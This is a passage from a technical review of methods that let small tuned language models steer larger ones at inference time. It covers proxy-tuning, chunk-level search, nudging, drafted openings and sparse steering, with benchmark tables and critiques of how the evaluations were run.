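| GSM, models tuned for the task | 9.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 76% | 49% |
| CodexEval (Python functions) | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 32% | 9% |
| DS-1000 (Python problems) | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 | 28% | Below zero |
| He and colleagues, 13B: average of six tasks | 54.9 | 70.6 | 70.6 | 76.5 | 73% | 0% |
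| Fan and colleagues, 13B: average of five tasks | 29.9 | 44.1 | 44.4 | 47.8 | 81% | 8% |

The problem is clearest in the row for He and colleagues. The method closed 73% of the gap by one measure, but the small model alone was just as accurate.

The two tests that steered a 13-billion-parameter model may be unfair to the method, since that model was less than twice the size of the guide and had little extra knowledge to contribute. A larger model should help most on tasks like recalling facts, but on the trivia questions in TriviaQA, Liu and colleagues' steered 13-billion-parameter model scored 55.9, practically the same as the small model's 55.8. With the same guide, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 62.7, almost matching direct tuning.

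Programming gave the worst results. The tuned small model was Code Llama, which Meta had trained further on large amounts of code. In three of four comparisons, the steered large model did worse than the small model alone. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger-scale general pre-training adds nothing once a model has specialised. But large models that received the code training scored far higher than the small one, so scale clearly helps when the large model itself is trained. The small model apparently learned something different in training from what the large model would have learned.

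The gap between an untuned and a tuned model includes basic skills such as answering the question at all. *GenARM* (2024) measured a narrower change. Its target, Tulu 2 70B, had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so only the effect of DPO was left to reproduce. The guide was a single 7-billion-parameter model, trained on preference data so that its log-probabilities served directly as rewards. On AlpacaEval 2, the guide recovered more than 70% of the improvement that DPO gave the 70-billion-parameter model. This is better evidence of transfer than most of the rows above, because the target could already follow instructions. The same guide beat DPO on a 7-billion-parameter target and nearly matched it at 13 billion, so it recovered a smaller share of DPO's benefit as the target grew.

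### Adjusting the strength and training the guide for its job

Liu and colleagues also tried multiplying the log-probability difference by a constant between 0.2 and 2. On TruthfulQA, answers became more truthful as the multiplier increased, but they were most informative at 0.4, perhaps because strong steering makes the model decline to answer more questions.

Fan and colleagues choose a new multiplier for each token. They measure the KL divergence between the small model's predictions before and after fine-tuning, then pick the multiplier that moves the large model's predictions by about the same amount. This raised the five-task average from 44.4 to 46.1, about half of the distance from the small tuned model to the large tuned one. The paper's abstract reports 96.4%, but that is the steered model's average divided by the large tuned model's, and by that measure the small model alone scores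 92%.

Adaptive strength reduces but does not eliminate the harm from a bad guide. When Fan and colleagues used a guide with 1.1 billion parameters, ordinary proxy-tuning lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, from 51.3 without a guide to 39.9. The adaptive version scored 48.3. The pattern on TruthfulQA was the same. Both tests draw on knowledge the large model already had, and the guide's errors overrode some of it.

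For image captioning, Azim, Rahman and Mohammed (2026), in *Adaptive Weighted Proxy Tuning*, trained a small network to set separate weights for the large model, the tuned small model and the untuned small model for each image. This adds about 0.03 seconds. They report results on a par with full fine-tuning on medical and everyday images, and significantly fewer mentions of objects that weren't there.

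The small model normally trains alone, although it is later used with two other models. Consistent proxy tuning, a different remedy from He and colleagues, calculates the training error from the combined predictions of all three models but updates only the small one, which therefore learns to correct the combination's remaining errors. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.0%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, ordinary proxy-tuning had lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 53.9% to 50.2%, and the new method raised it to 55.9%.

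This kind of training needs the large model's predictions for the training examples, which is expensive if a company charges for each query. In *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025) query the large model on a small, varied sample and fit a statistical model that estimates the large model's logits for the other examples. When an estimate is too uncertain, they query the large model instead. Average accuracy rose from 55.92% for the pre-trained model to 86.85%, with 1.38% of the queries that consistent proxy tuning would use. However, the small model is less general because it is fitted to one particular large model.

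### Steering across vocabularies

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* combines models with different vocabularies by converting each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte. After the text "hypot", for example, the next byte could be the "h" of "hypothesis" or the "e" of "hypotenuse". The program lists the token sequences that cover the text so far, including those whose last token runs past its end. It groups them by the byte that comes next and adds up the probabilities in each group. The number of conceivable sequences is enormous, but a tokenizer splits any given text in only one way, so the program discards sequences the tokenizer could never produce. So few remain that scoring a text requires processing less than one extra token on average. Generating text byte by byte is still slower than generating whole tokens.

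When the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 pair steered the untuned Llama 3.1 in this way, accuracy on GSM rose from 55.3% to 76.6%, well above the small tuned model's 51.9%. On MMLU, it rose from 27.8% to 59.5%, compared with 35.2% for the small tuned model. Part of the MMLU gain surely comes from getting the model to answer in a usable form, since 27.8% is close to what guessing among four options would give. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures the quality of conversational answers, the steered model scored 33.5%, the same as the small tuned model. The paper didn't include a directly tuned Llama 3.1, so we don't know how much of the gain from direct tuning this method achieves.

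### Personal information as the learned change

The log-probability difference can also come from a change in the small model's prompt instead of training. In *CoSteer* (2026), a small model on the user's device makes two predictions for each token, one with the user's profile and past writing in its prompt and one without. The difference between them is the effect of the private information. A large model in the cloud, whose prompt contains only the question, sends its logits to the device, which combines them with the small model's predictions, chooses a token and sends it back.

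In a writing test graded by GPT-4o, steering a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a 1.5-billion-parameter one raised the larger model's personalisation score from 7.63 to 8.50. The large model scored 8.60 when given the private information directly, so steering gave most of the benefit. Proxy-tuning with a small model fine-tuned on personal data did worse on eight of nine measures of overlap with reference texts.

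Other pairs did less well. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model made an 8-billion-parameter model's answers more personal but lowered their overall quality score from 7.69 to 7.29. A 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved a 32-billion-parameter model's personalised writing on most measures, but made practically no difference when users wanted answers in a particular style. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model steered a 32-billion-parameter one, the small model alone met requests for creative or concise answers better than the pair did.

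The privacy protection is also partial. The cloud never receives the profile, but it receives the full answer based on it, which may reveal private details. *CoSteer* suggests filtering them on the device. The method also needs a cloud service that reveals its logits and exchanges messages with the device at each token. One variant stops steering once the large model has been confident for several tokens in a row, which reduces this traffic.

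### Style or knowledge

To find out whether steering teaches the large model a manner of answering, gives it new information, or both, Liu and colleagues examined the tokens whose probabilities changed most. On TruthfulQA, these were largely words from stock phrases, such as "There is no scientific" and "is a common myth". In GSM solutions, steering raised the probability of the chosen token by 0.131 on the left side of equations, where the model sets up a calculation, and by 0.056 on the right, where it only fills in the result. Both findings suggest that chat tuning mainly transfers style and ways of approaching a problem. When the small model was instead fine-tuned for GSM, more than 99.7% of the steered models' solutions put the final answer after four hash signs, an arbitrary format that only the small model had learned.

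Their experiment with GPT-3.5 tested knowledge more directly. The model's training data reportedly ended in September 2021, and the 3,531 test questions concerned news from June 2022 to December 2023. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on articles retrieved for those questions, which raised its accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%. Adding the resulting change in Llama's predictions to GPT-3.5's raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. Llama improved GPT-3.5 despite being much less accurate, because it had information that GPT-3.5 lacked. But the gain was small even though the training articles were chosen to match the test. GPT-3.5's service also couldn't continue a partial answer, so the experiment covered only multiple-choice questions answerable with a single letter.

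A log-probability difference can also suppress knowledge. Investors who test a forecasting model on past data need it to ignore what happened afterwards. In *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, Merchant and Levy (2025) tuned one 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on facts to forget and another on facts to retain. Applying the difference between their log-probabilities to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 made it significantly less likely to name company takeovers it had memorised, with almost no loss on MMLU. But suppressing a fact is easier than supplying one, because the small models only have to identify which words to make less likely. On a separate news benchmark, even models that predict each word from the two before it were good enough for this.

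Merchant and Levy also found that style and knowledge are hard to separate in practice. For example, the large model may be about to name a company in a numbered list of shares when the small models both assign high probability to a ticker symbol. The difference between the small models' predictions then gives little information about which company to avoid. If only one small model assigns high probability to the large model's format, the difference reflects that mismatch in format and can make the output unstable.

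Most direct comparisons with a tuned large model use Llama 1, Llama 2, Falcon or Tulu 2, all from 2023. Tuning taught these models mainly to follow instructions and hold a conversation, which a small pair reproduces well. Developers now also train models to reason at length, and these comparisons don't show whether a small pair can pass on that ability.

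## Experiments that use a small model's score to search among a large model's drafts

Unlike emulated fine-tuning, weak-to-strong search uses the small pair only to choose which of the target's drafts to continue. Many targets in its tests already followed instructions well, often better than the guide. The tests are therefore more relevant to whether a weak model can improve a strong one, but harder to interpret.

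### Chunk-level beam search

Zhou and colleagues adapted beam search, an older text-generation method that extends several partial drafts at once. Their version has three settings: the number of drafts to keep (W), the number of continuations to sample for each draft (K), and the number of tokens (L) in each continuation, or chunk.

1. Start with W empty drafts, all answering the same prompt.
2. Have the target sample K chunks of L tokens for each draft. This gives W × K candidates.
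3. Have both small models compute the log-probability of each candidate, counting the whole draft so far and not only the new chunk. The score is the tuned model's figure minus the untuned model's.
4. Keep the W candidates with the highest scores and discard the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until all W drafts are complete. A draft that finishes early gains no more text but stays in the ranking. Return the draft with the highest score.

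Here is one round with W and K both set to 2, using invented log-probabilities.

| Candidate | Continues | Tuned | Untuned | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft A | −12 | −15 | 3 | Kept |
| 2 | Draft A | −9 | −10 | 1 | Discarded |
| 3 | Draft B | −20 | −24 | 4 | Kept |
| 4 | Draft B | −8 | −8 | 0 | Discarded |

The search keeps the two candidates that are least likely under the tuned model. Ranking by that model's log-probability alone would exactly reverse the order. Candidate 3 ranks first because fine-tuning made it about 55 times more likely (e^4), while candidate 4 stayed as likely as before. The small model would rarely generate candidate 3 itself, but it only has to score it, since the target has already generated it. In this round the search keeps one candidate from each draft, but both could have come from the same draft because all four are ranked together.

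Best-of-N is the special case in which W is 1, K is N and the chunk length L is unlimited, so the search uses the small pair's score once, to choose among N complete answers. If L were instead 1 and K covered the whole vocabulary, the target would have no influence on the result, because the search would rank every possible token by the small pair's score. Sampling only a few chunks from the target keeps the output close to what the target would normally write, so the search doesn't need to calculate a KL penalty.

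Shorter chunks steer more strongly because they let the search choose more often. Best-of-N can make a text at most N times as likely as it was under the target alone, because the text must first appear among the N samples. With chunks, the limit becomes W × K^R for W drafts, K continuations of each draft and R rounds. For a 50-token text, best-of-16 can raise the probability by a factor of at most 16, while a search with four drafts, four continuations of each and five-token chunks can raise it by a factor of up to about four million. The extra choices also give the search more opportunity to exploit errors in the score.

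The procedure needs only text from the target, because the program splits each chunk into the small models' tokens before scoring it. Frequent scoring is expensive with a commercial service that stores nothing between requests, because the service must reprocess the whole draft for each new chunk. Zhou and colleagues therefore used chunks of 100 tokens for GPT-3.5 and 30 tokens for the open models in the same test.

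### Tests with a gold reward

In the first experiments, the target models had to continue film reviews positively or summarise Reddit posts. The gold reward for reviews was the log-odds that a sentiment classifier gave to "positive". For summaries, it came from a reward model that Zhou and colleagues trained on human comparisons. The classifier agreed with held-out human labels 93% of the time and the reward model 74% of the time, so the gold reward for summaries is a fairly rough measure of human preference.

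The guide was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Zhou and colleagues first fine-tuned it on both the preferred and the rejected answers, which taught it the format, then applied DPO. They computed the score from the models before and after DPO, so it mostly reflected the preference rather than the format. The targets were Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and two larger GPT-2 models. Llama 3 8B is about 65 times the size of the guide.

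Zhou and colleagues set W, K and L to 4, 4 and 5 for search and compared it with best-of-16, which also samples 16 candidates at a time. On summaries, search beat the other inference-time methods by a wide margin and came close to direct fine-tuning of the large models. All the targets except GPT-2 Large were already better at summarising than the tuned guide, so a weaker model was improving stronger ones. On film reviews, emulated fine-tuning did better than search wherever the models shared the vocabulary it requires. However, the results for emulated fine-tuning were the best of five strengths tried, while search used the same settings throughout.

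They suggest that changing individual words, such as "hate" to "love", is enough to make a review positive, whereas a good summary depends on longer stretches of text. Their ablations, which vary one setting at a time, fit this explanation. With 16 candidates per round, reviews were best when the search kept one draft and sampled 16 continuations of it. Summaries were best with eight drafts and two continuations of each. Short chunks suited reviews, and chunks of intermediate length suited summaries. A few words show whether a review is positive, but the opening of a summary is a weaker indicator of its overall quality, so keeping several drafts helps.

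Zhou and colleagues also used the score as a reward to train two larger models on the review task by reinforcement learning. The models learned faster when rewarded every few tokens than when given a single reward at the end. After training, they also earned a higher gold reward than the tuned GPT-2.

### Repetitions by other researchers

*W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated both tasks with newly trained GPT-2 guides and more targets. On film reviews, chunk-level search improved all eight targets and beat best-of-16 on each. However, the tuned guide scored 4.09 on its own, while the best unsteered target scored 2.85. The summarising comparison is again more interesting, because the tuned guide scored only 0.12 on that task.

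| Target (summarising) | Alone | Best-of-16 | Chunk-level search | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | −0.60 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.20 | 1.86 | 1.83 | 2.00 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 2.14 | 1.81 | 1.33 | 2.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.57 | 1.43 | 1.89 | 2.19 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.39 | 2.26 | 2.42 | 2.46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.73 | 1.60 | 1.66 | 2.03 |
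| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 1.56 | 1.95 | 2.08 | 2.02 |

Chunk-level search improved four of the six targets that were better than the guide. It made the other two worse, and the drop for Llama 2 7B chat was large.

The last column shows Ding and colleagues' method, a tree search. Unlike chunk-level search, which discards drafts permanently, it keeps every partial text and can return to one it had set aside. Each branch's score is the best found anywhere below it. A bonus directs the search towards rarely visited branches, especially where the target's prediction of what comes next is uncertain. The bonus depends on the target's token probabilities, so the method can't steer a model that returns only text. Ding and colleagues tuned their own method's settings, whereas chunk-level search ran with its original ones.

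The results were worse when the guides were ordinary chat models and the task was to follow general instructions. Ding and colleagues used two pairs of small models, from Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion), to steer eight targets, and scored the answers with two reward models. In 16 of the 32 comparisons, chunk-level search scored lower than the target alone, and 11 of those 16 used the Qwen pair. Fine-tuning had improved the small Qwen model's own answers much less than the small Llama model's, so the difference between the two Qwen versions may contain less information about quality.

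With the same guides, tree search lowered the score in only three of the 32 comparisons, so much of the harm came from how chunk-level search used the guides' scores. But tree search also favours chunks that are likely under the target, so it may do less damage partly because it stays closer to what the target would have written.

Zhou and colleagues left open whether their method would help on questions with checkable answers. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) partly answers this, although its experiments used reward models as large as the targets for guidance. Chunk-level search raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, from 44.1% to 51.2%. Best-of-64 reached 52.5% and did at least slightly better on the other four tests. It was also faster, taking 1,293 minutes for 100 MMLU-Pro questions, while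 chunk-level search took 1,860. With a 3-billion-parameter target, neither method was consistently better. Searching in chunks can improve correctness, but it isn't always worth the extra effort, and these results don't show that a score from a pair of small models would be good enough.

### Steering models that already follow instructions

The best-known results come from AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own answers. Zhou and colleagues used two existing 7-billion-parameter pairs, Zephyr and Tulu 2, each a model before and after DPO. All the large models they steered had already been instruction-tuned. The table gives length-controlled win rates. The DPO-tuned Zephyr scores 13.2% by itself, and the DPO-tuned Tulu 2 scores 9.5%.

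| Target | Alone | Best-of-N, Zephyr | Search, Zephyr | Best-of-N, Tulu | Search, Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 10.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 11.6 | 13.2 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 16.2 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 16.7 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9 | 25.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.4 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 36.0 | 39.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0 | 19.6 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 19.8 |

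For the 7- and 8-billion-parameter targets, N was 16 and search kept four drafts with four continuations each. For the other targets, N was 4 and search kept two drafts with two continuations each. Emulated fine-tuning, which was possible only with the Llama 2 targets, changed their win rates by about one point or less.

With Zephyr as the guide, choosing among complete answers produced much of the benefit. Best-of-4 accounted for 2.2 of Llama 3 70B's 3.5-point gain and 3.6 of GPT-3.5's 4.1-point gain. Scoring partial answers mattered more with Tulu. If each prompt counted as either a win or a loss, a win rate near 35% would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the gap between 36.6% and 37.9% means little by itself. But search beat best-of-N in all ten pairings, and chance is unlikely to explain all ten results.

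Zhou and colleagues also ran an ordinary beam search without a guide, which looked for the target's own most probable answer. It raised Llama 3 70B's win rate by only half a point and lowered Llama 3 8B's by one point. The gains therefore depend on the guide's score, not just on more searching.

The Tulu results are surprising because DPO barely improved Tulu's own length-controlled win rate, from 9.0% to 9.5%, yet using the difference between Tulu before and after DPO as the search score raised Llama 3 70B's win rate by 4.7 points. A pair of models can evidently rank answers far better than either can write them, as Razin and colleagues' experiment with network routes also suggests.

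### Whether the guide shares the judge's taste

The information that improved the scores in these experiments may have come originally from GPT-4, which is stronger than the target model, so the results may not show a weak model improving a strong one. Zephyr's developers applied DPO using UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated answers from many models, and Tulu's developers used the same dataset. GPT-4 Turbo then judged the steered answers. The small pairs may have learned to favor the kinds of answers GPT-4 rates highly, and the search may have selected whichever of Llama's drafts were most like them.

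*Preference Leakage* (2025) gives a reason to take this seriously. It reports that model judges favour student models trained on data from a related model, which may be the judge itself, one that the judge inherits from, or another in the same family. The paper studies models that generate training data, whereas GPT-4 rated answers for UltraFeedback, so the bias may not be the same size there.

Zhou and colleagues also scored the answers with two reward models, UltraRM and Starling, and search scored higher on both. These results aren't conclusive, because UltraRM was trained on UltraFeedback and Starling on a dataset of GPT-4's rankings.

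A better control would change only the labels. Researchers could take the pairs of answers used to train Zephyr, have people choose the better answer in each, and train a second guide from the same starting model. Each guide would then steer the same target model, and both GPT-4 Turbo and a human panel would judge all the answers. If the gains come from preferences that GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo share, the guide trained on GPT-4's labels should have a clear advantage when GPT-4 Turbo judges, and that advantage should shrink or disappear when people judge. If people prefer the steered answers to unsteered ones with either guide, the improvement is real.

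One of Ding and colleagues' tests avoids most of the overlap. Its guide is Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, and one of its two scorers is a reward model fine-tuned on OpenAssistant conversations, which volunteers wrote and ranked. The tuned guide scored 0.64 on that reward model, and four target models scored higher without steering. Chunk-level search raised Qwen2.5 7B Instruct from 1.45 to 1.67 and Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.81 to 1.13, but it made the other two worse. A weaker model can therefore improve a stronger one when GPT-4's labels don't influence both the guide and the scorer, but the effect is much less dependable than the AlpacaEval results suggest.

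Even if shared preferences explain the whole gain, the method is still useful, because a developer could train a 7-billion-parameter model on an expensive judge's preferences and then use it to guide much larger models without retraining them. But the result would no longer be evidence that a supervisor can improve a target model with better judgement than its own.

### Guides trained to score each token

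Ordinary fine-tuning produces a log-probability difference as a by-product. Other researchers train the guide specifically for scoring. GenARM's guide is a single small model. As *PARM* (2025) explains, training adjusts it so that preferred answers get a higher reward, meaning a higher total log-probability, than rejected ones. During generation the rule is

log p_new = log p_target + (1/β) × log p_guide + constant

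This method doesn't subtract an untuned model, which saves one small-model pass per token. But all of the guide's probabilities then affect the result, including tendencies unrelated to the preference. Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMdoctor*, prove that as the strength 1/β grows without limit, the output at each step becomes the guide's most probable token. They call this a ceiling on performance. But the target still contributes at moderate strength, so the proof doesn't show that a steered model can never surpass its guide. Their own method combines the two models' probabilities in the same way, so the proof applies to it as well.

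Shen and colleagues also object that GenARM's training has to spread the reward over all of an answer's tokens, including neutral words like "and", because a preference label covers the whole answer. They instead prompt the target twice, once to be helpful and once to be unhelpful, and measure how much each token's log-probability differs between the two. Only tokens with a large difference receive a reward, positive in preferred answers and negative in rejected ones. They then train the small guide on these rewards, so it learns partly from the target it will later steer.

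On 300 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, with GPT-4o as judge, GenARM won 52% of comparisons against direct DPO, counting ties as half, which is indistinguishable from a draw. Shen and colleagues' method won 61%, though they were testing their own design against a rival's. With a 7-billion-parameter guide, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 scored 82.5%, compared with 82.0% for DPO, again practically a draw. Those two scores are against the small Tulu 2 model before preference training, so they aren't comparable with the win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

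According to *UniARM* (2026), GenARM combines several trained reward models, one for each preference, weighting each by how much the user values that preference. *PARM* instead uses one reward model and combines parts of its parameters, which avoids running a separate model for each preference.

*Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (2024) treats shifting probabilities and searching as two uses of the same kind of score. A value function V estimates how well an unfinished answer will turn out. A program can rank chunks by V or multiply each token's probability by an exponential of the change in V that the token causes. If V is the log-probability difference, the change caused by one token is that token's own log-probability difference, and the multiplication rule becomes emulated fine-tuning. The paper also trains explicit value functions, which predict the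 value directly. In principle, an explicit function could learn from the target's own endings, which would remove the mismatch that arises when a small pair judges partial answers by its own likely endings. This would require training another model, perhaps one for each target.

### Image and video generators

Text forces a choice between adjusting token probabilities and searching among drafts. Image generators known as flow models allow a more direct method. They begin with random noise and turn it into an image in many small steps, calculating at each step a velocity, which is the direction and amount by which to change the noisy image. Xie and colleagues, in their 2026 work on image and video, add the small pair's learned change to it:

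v_new = v_target + w × (v_tuned − v_untuned)

Here w sets the strength. The rule follows from the same reweighting as in language models. At a given noise level, multiplying the large model's probability density by the small pair's ratio to the power w changes the velocity by exactly this amount. The method therefore needs no search. But the small pair still estimates the finished image's quality from how the small models would finish it, so the estimate is approximate, as it is for partial answers in text.

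In one test, a 2.5-billion-parameter pair from Stable Diffusion 3.5 steered the 8-billion-parameter version. The large model's score rose from 0.68 to 0.90 on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Most of the gain came from positions, where the score rose from 0.28 to 0.91. But the small tuned model scored 0.93 overall, so on this measure there was no reason to use the large one. When steered by a different pair, tuned on a model of human preferences, the large model scored 0.336 on a separate preference measure, above both its unsteered score of 0.307 and the small tuned model's 0.332. Xie and colleagues don't compare these results with a large model trained directly on the same reward.

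As w increased, five of the six measures rose and then fell, while the accuracy of text within images levelled off. The method also worked between two FLUX models of equal size, where it recovered 70% of the improvement that tuning had given the source model. It worked between video models with 1.3 and 14 billion parameters as well. All the models must share a latent space, the compressed representation in which they build the image, whereas chunk-level search has no equivalent restriction.

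## Experiments in which the small model writes some of the words

In weak-to-strong search, the target writes every word and the small pair only chooses among its drafts. Other methods let a small tuned model write part of the answer. This makes sense if alignment training changes only a few of a model's word choices, because the small model then needs to supply only those words.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, found evidence that tuning leaves most of a model's token choices unchanged. They had a tuned model write answers, then checked how its untuned version ranked each token after the same preceding text. With Llama 2 7B, the untuned model ranked the tuned model's token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower were often words such as "However", "Here" and "cannot", which organise an answer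 or introduce a refusal. The two models agreed on most of the words that carried facts.

### Nudging

A program can't know in advance where a tuned version of the target would disagree with it, but Fei and colleagues found that low confidence in the untuned model's predictions is a sign of such disagreement. Positions where the untuned model's most likely token had a probability below 0.5 made up only 11% of the text, but they included over 80% of the positions where the tuned model's choice fell outside the untuned model's top three. Small tuned models often had the right word for these positions. On GSM, the large tuned Llama 2 model's choice was among the small tuned model's top three 83% of the time, although the figure for OLMo was only 38%.

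Nudging has the small model write one word whenever the probability of the large model's most likely token falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. Fei and colleagues insert whole words because single tokens caused problems. For example, when the small model wrote "Sure", Llama 2 tended to add "ly", and answers that began with "Surely" were usually worse. The small model also determines when the answer ends. Each time it is called, it drafts a few tokens ahead, and if the draft reaches the end of the answer, the program keeps the whole draft.

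One example of nudging asks how many students missed a basketball team if 39 girls and 4 boys tried out and 26 got called back. Without help, the untuned Llama 2 70B immediately answers 21. With nudging, its confidence is low at the start, so a small chat model writes "Sure, I'd". The large model continues with "love to help you with that" and keeps writing until its confidence drops again. The small model then adds "So, let's", and the large model continues with "start with the" and eventually reaches the correct answer, 17. Neither inserted phrase contains any arithmetic, but the second leads the large model to work in steps.

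The table gives average scores on eleven tests of mathematics, common sense, symbol puzzles and general knowledge, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Small and large model | Large untuned | Small tuned | Large nudged | Large tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B and 70B | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2, 2B and 27B | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo, 1B and 7B | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

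The nudged models clearly beat the small tuned ones, unlike many steered models in the log-probability experiments. With Gemma, the small model wrote about 5% of the tokens instead of the usual 10%. Fei and colleagues say that this 5% recovers 93% of the large tuned Gemma's performance, but the small model alone already reaches 75% by the same measure.

Two puzzles also make nudging look better against direct tuning than it otherwise would. One asks for the final state of a coin after several people may have flipped it, and the large tuned Llama and Gemma models tend to reply that the chance of either side is 50%. The other asks for the last letters of several words. Without these two tests, the large tuned Llama 2 model leads the nudged one by 61.6 to 60.0, and the large tuned Gemma model's lead grows to 80.6 against 71.6. Still, combining models helped greatly on the letter puzzle. The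 untuned Gemma solved 6.7% of the puzzles and the small tuned one 4.7%, but together they solved 86%.

On open-ended requests, GPT-4o rated nudged models about as highly as large tuned ones, and nudging made the untuned models much safer. Using a larger target model improved results far more than using a larger guide, which added little. The guide can come from an older model family. With Llama 2 7B as its guide, Gemma 2 27B solved 65.3% of GSM problems, although Llama 2 7B solves only 25.5% by itself.

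Llama 3 was an exception. Its developers had used the later stages of training to strengthen mathematics and reasoning, so the small tuned model had skills that the large untuned one lacked. On GSM, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.3% alone but only 68.5% when it nudged the 70-billion-parameter model, because the large model wrote most of the words and some of the small model's ability went unused.

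### Drafting the opening

*Well Begun is Half Done* has the small model write the beginning of the answer in one continuous stretch. Its method, Weak-to-Strong Decoding, is based on two measurements. The researchers took the first 100 tokens of more than 700 good answers and had large untuned models write nine alternative openings for each prompt. The untuned models assigned the good openings no higher probability than their own, even though the good openings led to better answers. The researchers then measured how predictable the next 50 tokens were from each point in a good answer. Predictability rose most sharply near the start, which they take to mean that the start is the difficult part.

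The second measurement is weaker evidence than it looks, because text tends to become more predictable as a model writes more of it. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) tested this in *LLM Probability Concentration* by changing the text a model had to continue, and concluded that this increase in predictability is largely separate from alignment. The ranking of openings is better evidence, since it shows that the target model would rarely choose a good opening on its own.

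The small model is Pilot-3B, a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model that the researchers tuned with DPO on 31,398 general prompts, none of them meant to teach mathematics or programming. It drafts up to 512 tokens. The target computes its own probability for each drafted token, and the program takes the geometric mean of these probabilities over six tokens at a time. The target takes over at the first point where this mean reaches 0.8. If five tokens have a probability of 0.95 and the sixth has 0.2, the mean is 0.73, so one unlikely token can delay the handover.

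| Untuned target | AlpacaEval 2, alone | With draft | GSM, alone | With draft | HumanEval, alone | With draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 2.5 | 20.1 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 54.3 | 56.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.5 | 23.7 | 82.3 | 82.5 | 51.8 | 53.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.3 | 23.3 | 82.6 | 85.5 | 62.8 | 65.9 |

The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, so the gains there are two to five problems. The drafts at least did not hurt performance in mathematics or programming, whereas DPO training had made Pilot-3B itself worse at both.

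The large gains on AlpacaEval are harder to attribute because the main comparison does not include Pilot-3B working alone. The paper plots when the handover happens but does not give an average share of drafted tokens. Handovers came early on GSM and later on AlpacaEval, and AlpacaEval scores rose when stricter settings made the small model write more. Much of the quality of some winning answers may therefore come from text that Pilot-3B wrote. But the target model also matters, since the improvement grew as the Gemma 2 target increased from 2 to 27 billion parameters.

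In a related design, the small model drafts throughout. In ordinary speculative decoding, the target's test for accepting drafted tokens removes the small model's influence on the output. *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) changes the test so that the output keeps the preferences the small model learned. If the small model was tuned optimally for its reward, the output follows the same distribution as a target tuned optimally for that reward. The paper reports higher gold rewards than other inference-time methods with less computation, but warns that a draft model tuned for one task may do badly on another.

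### Steering only at uncertain tokens

Like nudging, *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* intervenes only where the target is uncertain. At those points, the program uses scores from the guide, a value model, to reweight the target's ten most likely tokens. The guide writes none of the text itself.

The measure of uncertainty is entropy, the average of −log p over the possible next tokens. Entropy is zero when the target puts all its probability on one token and higher when it spreads its probability over many. The best threshold was usually about 1.0, the entropy of a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens. Overall, this rule worked better than steering at random positions, only in the opening, or where the target's attention reached furthest back in the text.

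Nearly every model did best with between 20% and 80% of its tokens steered, so steering every token was often wasteful and sometimes harmful. When every token was steered, stronger guidance lowered the Qwen3 models' scores on AlpacaEval prompts. Sparse steering allowed stronger guidance, probably because it left the target model's confident choices alone and gave the value model fewer chances to make mistakes.

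The scores came from a reward model by the same developer as the one that supplied the training scores, so a separate check with GPT-4o is useful. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4o gave these averages for 100 AlpacaEval prompts:

| Model | Untuned | Every token steered | Sparse steering | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 6.66 | 6.89 | 6.97 | 6.95 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.17 | 7.18 | 7.69 | 7.62 |
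| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.99 | 6.09 | 6.25 | 7.37 |

Sparse steering brought Qwen3 level with its tuned version, but Llama remained well behind its own. The untuned Qwen3 models already wrote numbered lists and coherent paragraphs, while the Llama models repeated themselves and echoed the question. When asked for help with hacking, the untuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model described itself as an AI language model programmed by OpenAI. Its pre-training text evidently included plenty of chatbot answers, so there was less for steering to add.

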